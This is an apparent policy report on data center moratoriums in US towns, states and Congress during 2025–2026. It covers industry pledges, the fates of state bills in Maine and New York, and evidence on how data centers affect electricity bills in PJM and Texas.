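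The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a New York Times figure of at least $156 billion for 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025 amid local opposition. That total counts the full announced value of each project, even a data center that opens only a year late. It also covers every kind of opposition, not just moratoriums. SemiAnalysis found only three projects that moratoriums would probably delay.

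The coalition responds to that low number by arguing that a moratorium also discourages companies that have not applied. In February the Data Center Coalition (2026) opposed a Maryland bill for a statewide pause, even though the bill exempted projects that already had permits. Khara Boender, the coalition's director of state policy, wrote that the bill would still send a "strong negative signal" and make other industries doubt Maryland's long-term commitments. Investors do care about such signals, but the effect is very hard to measure, and the coalition's letter includes no estimate.

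### The national argument

President Trump wants data centers built quickly to advance AI, the Washington Examiner reported in June. Developers and technology companies argue that the country must build to remain a global AI power, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026). They see China as the main rival. Because AI depends on computing power, a country that builds faster can have better models sooner and use them more widely. If AI matters a great deal for military and economic power, losing even a year could be serious.

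A town board has little reason to consider whether a data center would strengthen the country's position. Its residents would get the noise and the power lines, while the benefit would be spread over the whole country. Each board would also be right to think that its refusal alone makes no difference, although hundreds of refusals might.

The SemiAnalysis audit suggests that local moratoriums have made little difference so far. Developers who meet resistance can often build elsewhere, and a national need for more computing power does not make any particular field in Texas or New York the right place for it. The argument from national need would be much stronger if so many places refused data centers that companies ran out of good sites with available power.

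Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the data center buildout itself raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but he assumed that 75% of it went to imports, which do not add to US output.

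Total spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, so a 0.3% gain in GDP is worth roughly $100 billion a year. Furman finds that the accompanying stock market boom matters more than the buildout itself. Together they raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Some of the extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which hurts housing and other investment. Furman expects data center spending to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of this year. If it levels off there, its own contribution would reach about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028.

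These numbers are much smaller than one that Furman himself made famous. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg 2025) reported Furman's calculation that the economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centers and information processing technology. The new estimate is a better guide to what the country would lose without the boom, because it accounts for imports and the Federal Reserve's response, while the earlier one simply left the investment out of GDP growth. Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global estimated that GDP was about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on the earlier trend, but they also counted software, research and power construction.

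Furman warns that his is one model and "not the definitive truth." It also leaves out productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are still small and debatable. Even so, his estimate weakens the argument that local pauses endanger the economy. In the model, ending the whole data center boom and erasing the AI stock gains would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. That is far from a recession, though Furman does not assume the model is right about this. Delaying three projects would lower growth much less. The argument from national power is better, because it depends on what AI will be able to do rather than on construction spending.

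### What companies now offer, and whether towns can hold them to it

Companies have responded to the opposition with public promises, mostly about electricity. Technology executives met President Trump on March 4 to commit to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Data Center World's *Tech Leaders Sign Trump Administration Pledge to Pay Their Share* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were among the first to sign. They promise to supply or buy new power for their data centers, to pay for the grid upgrades those centers need, and to pay for the power reserved for them even if they do not use it. The pledge also covers local hiring and help for the grid in emergencies. More than 300 organizations have joined, including utilities, state governors and developers such as DataBank, whose expansion in Orangetown is disputed.

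Other promises deal with the buildings themselves. DC BLOX (2026) published a ten-part Community Commitment on September 8. The company says it will pay for all the power infrastructure its data centers need, shield its outdoor lights, and have independent specialists test the noise at the property line and retest it later. It also says it chooses cooling methods that save water, including closed-loop systems, in which the same water circulates through sealed pipes instead of evaporating. According to the CoreWeave page *The Data Center Questions Everyone Is Asking, Answered*, filling such a system for the first time takes about half an Olympic swimming pool of water for a medium-sized data center, and daily use after that is no more than an office building's. Closed loops have trade-offs, since the choice of cooling also affects how much electricity a data center uses.

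Microsoft announced its own plan in January. It promised to cover its own electricity costs, replenish water and not ask for lower property taxes, according to a collection of industry news by the GitHub user pranava0x0. In March, according to the same collection, Microsoft said it would stop signing nondisclosure agreements that keep communities uninformed about new proposals. If it keeps that promise, residents near its sites will have one less reason to ask for a moratorium.

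Some companies also offer money. Amazon is giving more than $7 million to Montgomery County, Missouri, where it is building a $10 billion campus, according to the industry group NetChoice. That includes $3 million for emergency dispatch and more than $1 million for a gathering space at the county fairgrounds. The gift is large for a rural county but less than 0.1 percent of the project's cost. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* calls such donations "performative" and compares them with the property tax breaks that cost Oregon's public schools an estimated $275 million in 2024.

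Opponents' main objection is that nobody can enforce these promises. The NAACP demands legally binding commitments instead of voluntary promises, along with public data on water and energy use. The industry's own lawyers give opponents some reason to worry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers* (2026) advises companies that "broad principles preserve operational flexibility," though it adds that communities and regulators will take specific promises more seriously. DC BLOX's promise to meet local noise limits is specific, but the company already has to obey those limits.

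The White House replies that the parties who set power prices have now joined the pledge too. This helps because a utility can write the promises into its contracts and rates. But a governor's signature does not bind the state commission that approves those rates, and more signatures do not give a household a way to sue. The pledge also does not cover noise, wetlands or distance from houses, so DataBank could comply fully and still build the expansion that Orangetown's residents oppose.

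Companies that want to build again have a reason to keep their word. One city that hosts a Meta data center did not require the company to sign agreements for its community investments. Barnes, speaking for the city, told the Daily Herald that a company that treats one community badly may have trouble building its next data center. This incentive is stronger for Meta, which builds many data centers, than for a small developer that plans to sell its only project.

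A town that doesn't want to rely on a company's reputation has to get the terms in writing before it approves the project. Kassir advises local governments and utilities to decide early what they want and put it into development agreements, connection requirements and electricity rates, because they lose most of their bargaining power after approval. Some developers say they will cooperate. Prologis, for example, promises to document its commitments on major projects, including those on site design and traffic. But a town can enforce those commitments only if they are also part of a contract or a condition of the permit.

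## The case for deciding at state or national level

A town that bargains well with a developer gets good terms only for itself. A data center's effects on electricity prices and air quality extend beyond the town, and a developer who dislikes the terms can look for land in a neighboring one. Many people conclude that towns should not decide alone, but they disagree about what a higher government should do. Some want one clear set of rules for a whole state, and some want a pause across a state or the country. Others want regulators to make companies disclose what they are building and pay for its effects.

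### One set of rules for a state

Local governments in Texas have responded to data centers in very different ways. San Marcos has banned new ones, Fort Worth is considering a pause while it revises its rules on noise, cooling and setbacks, and Hood County is defending a lawsuit over its review of developers' plans. *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, an essay from Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government, calls this a growing patchwork. The group argues that companies investing billions of dollars need to know what a permit requires, and that they can't plan if every city and county treats the industry differently.

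Texas Policy Research also points out that Texas cities and counties get their authority from the state, and that counties have only the powers the Legislature or the Texas constitution grants them. It wants the Legislature to clarify how county planning powers, subdivision rules and vested rights fit together. It argues that anyone who wants new local powers should first have to show that existing law is inadequate, since neighbors can already sue for nuisance or trespass. The group does not propose a specific statewide standard for data centers, but clearer limits on county power would probably leave counties less room to block them.

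Hill County's experience supports the argument for clearer law. The county paid $100,000 of a developer's legal fees, which it would have avoided if a statute had clearly allowed or forbidden its moratorium. The complaint about a patchwork of local rules is weaker, because land-use rules have always differed from town to town, including those for warehouses and quarries. Nuisance law is also a poor substitute for zoning, because homeowners usually sue after the noise has started and have to pay a lawyer to do it.

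Local officials reply that they know the site and have to live with the result. Greg Fagan, supervisor of Perth, New York, cited a desire to keep local control when his town passed its moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). In a June resolution, St. Lawrence County affirmed local authority over where data centers go and urged all its municipalities to consider a pause.

Most legislatures seem to favor local control. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a memo for that state's lawmakers, found that most siting proposals would preserve or expand local authority. A new South Dakota law bars the state from preempting local rules that limit or prohibit data centers. Florida's new law lets communities set stricter standards and refuse projects.

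### A pause across a state or the country

The argument for a wider pause is that towns have a collective action problem, in which each acts sensibly for itself but the result is bad for all of them. According to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills for every customer in the utility's region. Developers also move to nearby places with weaker protections when they meet local opposition. One project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water.

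If developers behave that way, even a state moratorium is limited by the state's borders. Two of the neighbors who complained about Orangetown's data centers live in New Jersey, so neither the town board nor New York's legislature answers to them. The AI Now Institute therefore wants a temporary national moratorium, during which states, utility commissions and local governments would write permanent protections. The proposal would also bar the federal government from overriding stricter state and local rules. More than two hundred environmental groups have also called for a national pause.

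Shared electric bills are a good reason to decide at state or national level, because people who may have to pay for a data center often can't vote in the town that approves it. The evidence that local pauses push projects elsewhere is much weaker. Memphis is one example, but the SemiAnalysis audit found that moratoriums had rarely delayed a known project. A national pause would also stop data centers in places that have spare power and want them.

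Local officials are divided on whether the state should decide. New York's Democratic legislators said they acted after hearing from local governments that felt overwhelmed, Newsday reported. Dan Panico, the Republican supervisor of Brookhaven on Long Island, asked the state to support a regional approach to siting while his town weighed a moratorium (Newsday). Officials who want a data center object that a statewide pause takes the decision away from towns that would approve one. This argument helped defeat Maine's bill.

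### Oversight in place of pauses

*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institution Brookings, argues that pauses do not reduce the demand for computing power or affect projects already underway. When a pause ends, a town still needs to know how much water and electricity a data center would use, and researchers' estimates vary greatly because companies don't disclose the figures. Brookings recommends audits, reporting requirements and community benefit agreements, which are contracts that commit a developer to pay for or provide specific local benefits. It also wants binding protections for ratepayers instead of voluntary pledges, and warns that overly broad bans could harm the digital economy.

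Residents near xAI's data center in Memphis feared that the company's gas turbines would worsen the air in an area with a high cancer risk, and a community organization began monitoring the pollution itself. A moratorium on new applications would not have helped them, but a regulator with the power to demand emissions data might have.

A town official could answer that the pause makes oversight possible. The task force that Marianne Flores proposed in East Fishkill is close to what Brookings recommends. In its commentary, Brookings accepts pauses that give communities time to ask questions and negotiate. It objects much more to boards that pause and then do nothing. Disclosure alone also has the serious weakness that residents learn what is coming but gain no power to refuse it.

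Disclosure rules have been hard to pass in state legislatures too. Delaware's legislature passed a bill on June 24 to stop state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements that hide large data center projects, and the bill was before the governor in July. According to the North Dakota Legislative Council, similar bills stalled or failed in nine states. Florida's new law requires officials to disclose development agreements, but only after 12 months of secrecy. That may be too late, since local officials can endorse a project at a single meeting, as Hood County's commissioners did with Project Patriot.

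### Whether legislatures lagged

Towns could say that they acted because their legislatures did not. This is wrong about electricity costs and mostly right about moratoriums.

ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative* (2026) counted about 200 bills in 46 states as most of the year's first legislative sessions were ending. Sixteen states had enacted a total of 30 new laws. MultiState counted more than 300 bills in the first six weeks of the year, so the two firms must define a data center bill differently. Tech Policy Press' *Data center discontent drives state legislation surge* found that the main change was a move away from encouraging development.

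Many of the new laws make data centers pay for their own power supply. The North Dakota Legislative Council describes several:

- Alabama's utility commission must check that contracts with data centers of 150 megawatts or more cover the extra cost of serving them and benefit other customers.
- South Dakota applies its cost rules from 10 megawatts, and a data center there must also cover costs that remain if it leaves or cuts its demand.
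- In Tennessee, a utility that wants to raise rates must first state in writing that data centers did not cause the increase.
- Oklahoma requires separate terms for customers of 75 megawatts or more, lasting at least ten years. Such customers must also tell the county and adjacent owners about a land purchase within 60 days, though by then the sale is complete.

Nebraska required community benefit agreements. By August Pennsylvania had enacted what its governor called the "strictest guardrails in the nation," and Texas had halted new data center connections to its grid pending an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

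These laws deal with a cost that towns could not have controlled. But they do not specify how far a data center should be from a house, which a township board needs to know when it reviews an application. Legislatures mostly left that question to local governments, and in South Dakota and Florida they clearly did so on purpose.

### Moratorium bills in fifteen states

Legislators in 15 states introduced bills for a moratorium during the 2025–26 sessions. News From The States reported at least 11 states as of March 6 in *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026), and the Washington Examiner reported 14 as of June 2. Delaware is the fifteenth. The count excludes Kansas, whose bill targeted only counties short of water. State lawmakers therefore took up the idea before most of the towns that acted in June, but did not enact it.

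Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026) reports that moratorium bills in Georgia, South Dakota, Virginia and Wisconsin had failed by early June. Oklahoma's bill had missed its deadlines, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*. Maine's governor had vetoed a bill, and New York's legislature had just passed one. By July, bills had also failed in Maryland, Minnesota and New Hampshire. None of the 15 states is known to have a legislated moratorium in December.

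Supporters are trying again in several states. New York's bill had not yet reached the governor on December 2 (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Two Maine legislators announced a plan to regulate data centers (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (The Alexandria Brief, 2026) describes bills for the session that begins in January. One of them, a three-year pause, comes from a senator who represents part of Loudoun County, which the industry often cites to show how data centers add to a tax base (Thompson, 2026, *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*). Lawmakers in New Mexico, which is not one of the 15 states, plan a bill for 2027 after concerns about a development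 called Project Jupiter (Salas, 2026, *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session*).

| State and bill | Size covered | Length or end of pause | Early June 2026 | December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No enactment confirmed | North Dakota Legislative Council |
| Georgia, HB 1059 | None specified | December 2028 | Failed | Failed | Stateside |
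| Maine, LD 307 | Over 20 MW | November 2027 | Vetoed April 24 | Dead; new plan announced | Rockefeller Institute; Butts |
| Maryland, HB 120 | None specified | Unconfirmed | Failed by July | Failed | North Dakota Legislative Council |
| Michigan, HB 5594 and 5595 | None specified | April 2027 | Introduced | No enactment confirmed | Rockefeller Institute |
| Minnesota, SF 4298 | 100 MW | July 2027 at the earliest | Failed by July | Failed | North Dakota Legislative Council |
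| New Hampshire, HB 1265 | None specified | 1 year | Failed by July | Failed | North Dakota Legislative Council |
| New York, A11560 and S10642 | 20 MW | 1 year | Passed June 4 | Unsigned on December 2; separate executive order since July 14 | North Dakota Legislative Council; Dalban |
| Oklahoma, SB 1488 | 100 MW | November 2029 | Failed | Failed | McGuireWoods |
| Pennsylvania, HB 2533 | 25 MW | 3 years | Introduced | No enactment confirmed | Rockefeller Institute |
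| South Carolina, H 5526 | 5 MW | Until the legislature adopts an oversight framework | Introduced | No enactment confirmed | Rockefeller Institute |
| South Dakota, SB 232 | 50 MW | June 30, 2027 | Failed | Failed | Stateside |
| Vermont, S 205 | 100 MW | 2030 | Introduced | No enactment confirmed | Rockefeller Institute |
| Virginia, HB 1515 | 1 MW | July 2028, or once all grid requests are met | Failed | Failed; new bills filed | Stateside; The Alexandria Brief |
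| Wisconsin, SB 1061 and AB 1099 | 100 MW | Until certain conditions are met | Failed | Failed | Stateside |

The state bills' thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. Virginia's bill would have covered an ordinary small data center, while those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin applied only to very large ones. Even supporters of a statewide pause disagreed about what it should stop.

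### Maine's veto

On April 14, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium. The bill, LD 307, would have paused data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027 and created a Maine Data Center Coordination Council to study their effects on the grid and ratepayers.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a data center project already underway in Jay, on the site of the Androscoggin Mill, which closed in 2023. Supporters expected the project to give the area a large economic boost, and Brookings says it had strong community support. Stateside reports that Mills also said she would go ahead with a similar council.

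In Jay, local control was an argument for building a data center, because a statewide moratorium would have overruled a community that wanted one. A law limiting local vetoes would likewise overrule communities that object. The legislature could have met Mills's objection by adding a short exemption for this one promising project. But other towns with closed mills would then have good reason to ask for their own exemptions, and if the state granted enough of them, it would again be deciding case by case.

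The veto protected one project but left the rest of Maine without a state moratorium. Butts lists Wells, North Berwick, Brownfield, Eliot, Peru, Freedom, Sabattus and Wiscasset among the municipalities that have since acted on their own. On November 12, Senator Nicole Grohoski and Representative Sophie Warren, who had both supported LD 307, announced their plan for the new legislature, which was due to be sworn in on December 2.

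### New York's pause

New York has a statewide pause, but not the one its legislature passed. Press accounts often blur the two.

The legislature's version is the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The New York State Assembly's *A11560 Summary* lists its Senate number as S10642. According to PRIA's legislative tracker page, *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, the bill went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee on June 1 and reached the floor calendar on June 3. The Assembly passed it on June 4, and the Senate passed it later that day. The New York State Senate's June 5 press release, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), confirms the date of both votes.

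The Assembly voted 102–39 and the Senate 44–16, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*. Legislators voted largely along party lines. PRIA lists a 43–17 House vote, but that is too few votes for the Assembly, so it may be a slightly different count of the Senate vote.

The bill moved quickly because the legislature had little time. Long budget negotiations had left about a week for everything else, so sponsors combined the language of five data center bills into one, Assemblymember Anna Kelles explained in a newsletter (New York State Assembly (2026)). The combined bill includes a one-year moratorium, during which the Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Existing data centers, permit renewals and projects already under construction would be exempt. During that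 year, the department would study the industry's combined effects on power, water, air, noise, farmland and public health.

New York's bill also contains provisions that would outlast the pause, and they include most of what Brookings wants. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge them for the infrastructure they need. Developers would have to disclose their expected use of power and water, attend a public hearing in the host community, and invest in local improvements, with independent audits to check that they had. Data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to reach 90% renewable power by 2040.

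The Business Council of New York State's *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A.11560 (Rules/Barrett)* objects to both parts of the bill. It argues that the bill would, for the first time, impose state wage schedules on private projects that receive no economic development aid. It also calls the moratorium unclear, because the bill exempts projects that have started construction but leaves the status of others uncertain. The complaint about clarity is reasonable, and amendments could fix the drafting.

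Governor Kathy Hochul had suggested that local governments were better placed to decide about data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. Later in June she said the state was "under enormous pressure to make some decisions on these projects." On July 14 she signed Executive Order No. 62, which took effect immediately. Her staff told Axios that an order was the fastest route and that she would keep negotiating with the legislature (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026).

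The order is much narrower than the bill. It pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, but exempts some uses, such as manufacturing, medical care and education. It does not cover applications that the department had already judged complete, and it applies only to permits that officials have discretion to refuse. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) advises that data centers can still proceed if they need only routine registrations or coverage under an existing general permit.

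The order could, however, last longer than the bill's moratorium, because it has no fixed deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause ends when the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide environmental impact statement, which Hochul expects to take about a year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) nevertheless reported a pause of "up to one year."

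The projects behind the state's biggest disputes exceed even the governor's higher threshold. The Rockefeller Institute describes proposals of 635 megawatts near Massena, 300 each in Tonawanda and Lysander, 200 in Ilion and 180 in Albany. The smallest is more than three times the governor's limit. The New York State Senate counted 28 large data centers waiting to connect to the grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts, or about 346 each on average. The order therefore covers most of the requested power, provided the projects need a discretionary permit and had not finished their applications.

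Local permitting continues during the state's pause. A developer can still ask a town for a rezoning, and a town with an old zoning code still has to respond. Orangetown and Clarkstown both adopted their own pauses after July, so the governor's order was not enough for them.

Hochul has until the end of the year to sign the bill, veto it or ask for amendments, according to *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie said in July that she did not appear to be planning a veto. Assemblymember Bill Conrad, who represents Tonawanda, expected her to seek changes and told BTPM (2026) that such bills are usually not signed until December. Gonzalez was still rallying support on December 2.

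### Why statehouses moved slowly

A township board meets all year and can adopt a pause within weeks. Many legislatures meet for only a few months, and a bill that misses a deadline must wait for the next session, as Oklahoma's did. The Texas Legislature holds a regular session only every other year, so counties that faced developers in 2026 could not get new powers, or a clear refusal, before January 2027. The legislative calendar is probably the best single explanation for the states' delay, but it does not explain New York, where both chambers acted within days and the bill then went six months without a decision.

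States had spent years trying to attract data centers. According to the North Dakota Legislative Council, at least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, 14 exempt the electricity of qualifying data centers from sales tax, and 11 partly waive their property tax. In 2026 lawmakers in at least 28 states proposed changes to these incentives. New Hampshire and South Dakota considered both moratoriums and new incentives in the same period. Proposals in Connecticut, Georgia and Washington would have tightened the rules for future data centers while letting existing ones keep their benefits. Oregon compromised by pausing one of its standard property tax breaks for a year while letting construction continue.

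Governors slowed the process in two of the states that came closest to a general pause. Mills rejected her state's bill, and Hochul replaced hers, at least for now, with a weaker order. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the utility commission to make data centers pay for electric infrastructure and promised to put the commission's rules into law next session. Governors have to answer for lost investment more than individual legislators do, which may be why they favored exemptions and cost rules over a general pause.

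The effect of industry lobbying is harder to assess. The Data Center Coalition sent a letter opposing Maryland's bill, which failed, but most moratorium bills failed, and the letter alone does not show that the coalition changed any votes. In New York, both chambers passed a moratorium bill over the business lobby's opposition. Legislators did cut the proposed pause from three years to one, and Heastie cited the shorter length when he answered industry criticism. Legislators may have shortened the pause to satisfy companies or to get a bill that Hochul might sign.

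### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have introduced the main bill for a national pause. It would cover data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts and use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. State moratoriums usually end on a set date or after a study, but Congress is divided, so this pause could last for many years.

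The bill had gained little support by July, according to Brookings, mainly because members of both parties feared losing ground to China. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has nonetheless called for a national moratorium. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has backed one in her state.

Bills about electricity costs have had better prospects. The Ratepayer Protection Act advanced in the House in the summer. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a separate bill meant to keep data centers from raising household electric bills. The current status of both measures is unconfirmed. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

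## What data centers do to electricity bills, water, tax revenue and jobs

Opponents tell Congress, state legislatures and town boards that data centers raise electricity bills and drain water supplies, while developers say they bring tax revenue and jobs. The evidence is clearest on jobs. A data center needs many builders for a few years and few workers afterward. The tax revenue it brings depends mostly on the exemptions that the state and county grant. Data centers seem to have lowered average electricity rates slightly up to 2024, but they have since raised costs in a large region that is short of power plants. The effect on water is the hardest to judge, because two data centers of the same size can use very different amounts and many operators do not report their use.

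### How a large new user changes other people's rates

A regulated utility recovers the cost of its plants and lines through the rates its customers pay. Much of that cost stays the same however much electricity people use. A large new customer adds to the cost if the utility has to build for it, but its payments also cover part of the existing cost. Other customers' rates fall if the new customer pays more than it adds to the cost, and rise if it pays less.

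A hypothetical utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $500 million, or 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour sold. A data center that draws about 230 megawatts around the clock would buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If everyone pays the same rate, the utility could then spend about $100 million a year on new plants and lines without charging other customers more. The table shows the effect on a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year when the new costs are below or above that amount. All the figures are invented for illustration.

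| Case | Fixed costs to share | Kilowatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Change in the household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $500 million | 10 billion | 5.00 cents | None |
| Data center needs $60 million a year in new equipment | $560 million | 12 billion | 4.67 cents | $40 less |
| Data center needs $160 million a year | $660 million | 12 billion | 5.50 cents | $60 more |
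| Utility spends the $160 million, but the data center never opens | $660 million | 10 billion | 6.60 cents | $192 more |
| Special tariff charges the data center the whole $160 million | $500 million | 10 billion | 5.00 cents | None |

A special tariff for large users puts data centers in their own customer class and charges them for the equipment they need. It usually comes with a long contract and a minimum payment, so the data center keeps paying even if it uses less power than it asked for. Oklahoma's new ten-year terms are an example. The tariff protects households from the two expensive cases in the table, but they lose the $40 saving in the cheap case unless the tariff also makes the data center contribute to the older equipment.

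The table leaves out the price of the electricity itself. Many utilities and retailers buy power in a wholesale market, where a large new buyer can push up the price for everyone, and a special tariff does little to prevent that. If the wholesale price rose by 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same household would pay $36 more a year, however carefully regulators had divided the cost of the lines.

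### What has happened to bills so far

Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026). The report projects that their share will reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. In that projection, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in electricity demand over those years, so utilities would have a lot to build even without them.

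The best evidence that data centers can lower bills comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Two of the three economists work at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Developers may pick states where power was going to stay cheap anyway, so the economists compared states by the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan had assigned to each, rather than by their number of data centers. Data centers need fiber-optic cable, and companies laid much of it along those highways. The plan should affect today's electricity rates only through data centers, population and economic output, and the economists controlled for the last two.

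Watten and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4%. By that estimate, the growth in data centers from 2019 to 2024 would have cut the typical customer's rates by about 6%. The exact number is uncertain because highway mileage is a fairly weak predictor of data centers, but they could still rule out an increase using a test designed for that problem. States with a lot of highway may also have had cheap power for some other reason, such as good wind or nearby gas.

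Studies of counties tentatively point the other way. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found higher electricity prices from 1995 to 2020 in counties where data centers had grown. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect shrank by almost 90% and was no longer statistically significant. A revised version of the paper uses a different method and again reports higher prices, but only some years after data centers arrive. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng estimate an increase of about 5% in the places where they could measure one cleanly, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*. Comparing counties is an awkward way to measure the effect because one utility often charges the same rates across many of them.

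The EPRI result also covers a period when data centers were smaller and the grid had spare capacity. Developers added 21.3 gigawatts nationwide over those ten years. In a summary of their study, the economists warn that new supply could cost more than existing supply if turbines and transformers stay scarce, and that the benefit reverses if the expected data centers do not come.

Generating capacity is already scarce in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available when demand peaks, and customers pay for this availability on top of the electricity they use. The price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, and has since stayed above $320, according to the State of New Jersey (2026). In July 2026, the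 price reached the cap that federal regulators had approved, bringing the total to $16.4 billion (PJM (2026)).

Joseph Bowring, whose firm is PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of that to data centers. Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the total, Utility Dive reports. The July amount, $6.3 billion, comes to about $97 for each of the region's 65 million people. That figure is only a rough guide, because businesses pay some of it and many suppliers own plants or have contracts that shield them from the auction price. These charges began after most of the period EPRI studied, so its finding and Bowring's can both be right.

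Much of the money is for data centers that do not exist yet. They accounted for $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, almost all of the amount the monitor attributed to data centers (Utility Dive). This is the expensive case in the table, in which customers pay for power that may go unused. Bowring says companies cannot keep the promise they made at the White House to protect consumers while they buy in the same auction as everyone else. He wants data centers to bring their own power plants or buy through a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

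### What Texas households might pay by 2030

Texas has its own grid, so researchers can model how the cost of a new data center reaches household bills. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, assumed that developers would finish 371 announced projects by 2030, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts. They used a model to find the cheapest combination of new power plants and transmission lines to serve those projects, then calculated the resulting wholesale prices and transmission charges.

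In the main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 more a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the estimate uses. About two-thirds of the 1.64 cents comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new power lines.

That division matters because politicians talk mostly about making data centers pay for transmission lines. If data centers paid none of the transmission costs, the increase would be 1.87 cents, only 0.23 more than in the main case. Letting developers build gas plants next to their data centers makes a bigger difference, lowering the increase to 0.92 cents, because less power has to travel over crowded lines. Electricity bills would not reflect the burden on neighbors of living beside a gas plant.

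In July 2026, the Texas governor's office promised in *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* that residential customers "will not foot the bill for this industry's growth." If the model is roughly right, Texas cannot keep that promise just by changing who pays for the power lines. It would also need enough new power plants, in the right places, to hold down the wholesale price.

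The model's main weakness is its assumption that developers will build everything they have announced. When Zhou and colleagues included only a quarter of the projects, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of them. Texas households would therefore notice the increase even if far fewer data centers were built, but nobody knows how many will be.

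### Why much of the Texas queue will not be built

In May 2026, large users were asking ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, for 439 gigawatts of connections, according to Martinez. About 89% of this was for data centers. The total was about five times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts. Requests had stood at about 410 gigawatts in March (ERCOT (2026)) and reached 474 by June (ERCOT (2026)).

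These numbers measure interest in building in Texas rather than future electricity demand. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a company could join the queue by filling out a form, and that speculators did so without the money or approvals to build. Companies also appear to have requested power at several sites when they wanted only one, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In April, ERCOT forecast that demand would reach 368 gigawatts in 2032, but its officials say the forecast is wrong.

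ERCOT's remedy is to study projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero for developers who already have land and financing. This year state regulators proposed deposits of $50,000 per megawatt, which would reduce the number of other projects. Developers would have to post about $22 billion to keep all 439 gigawatts in the queue, and few speculators would post their share.

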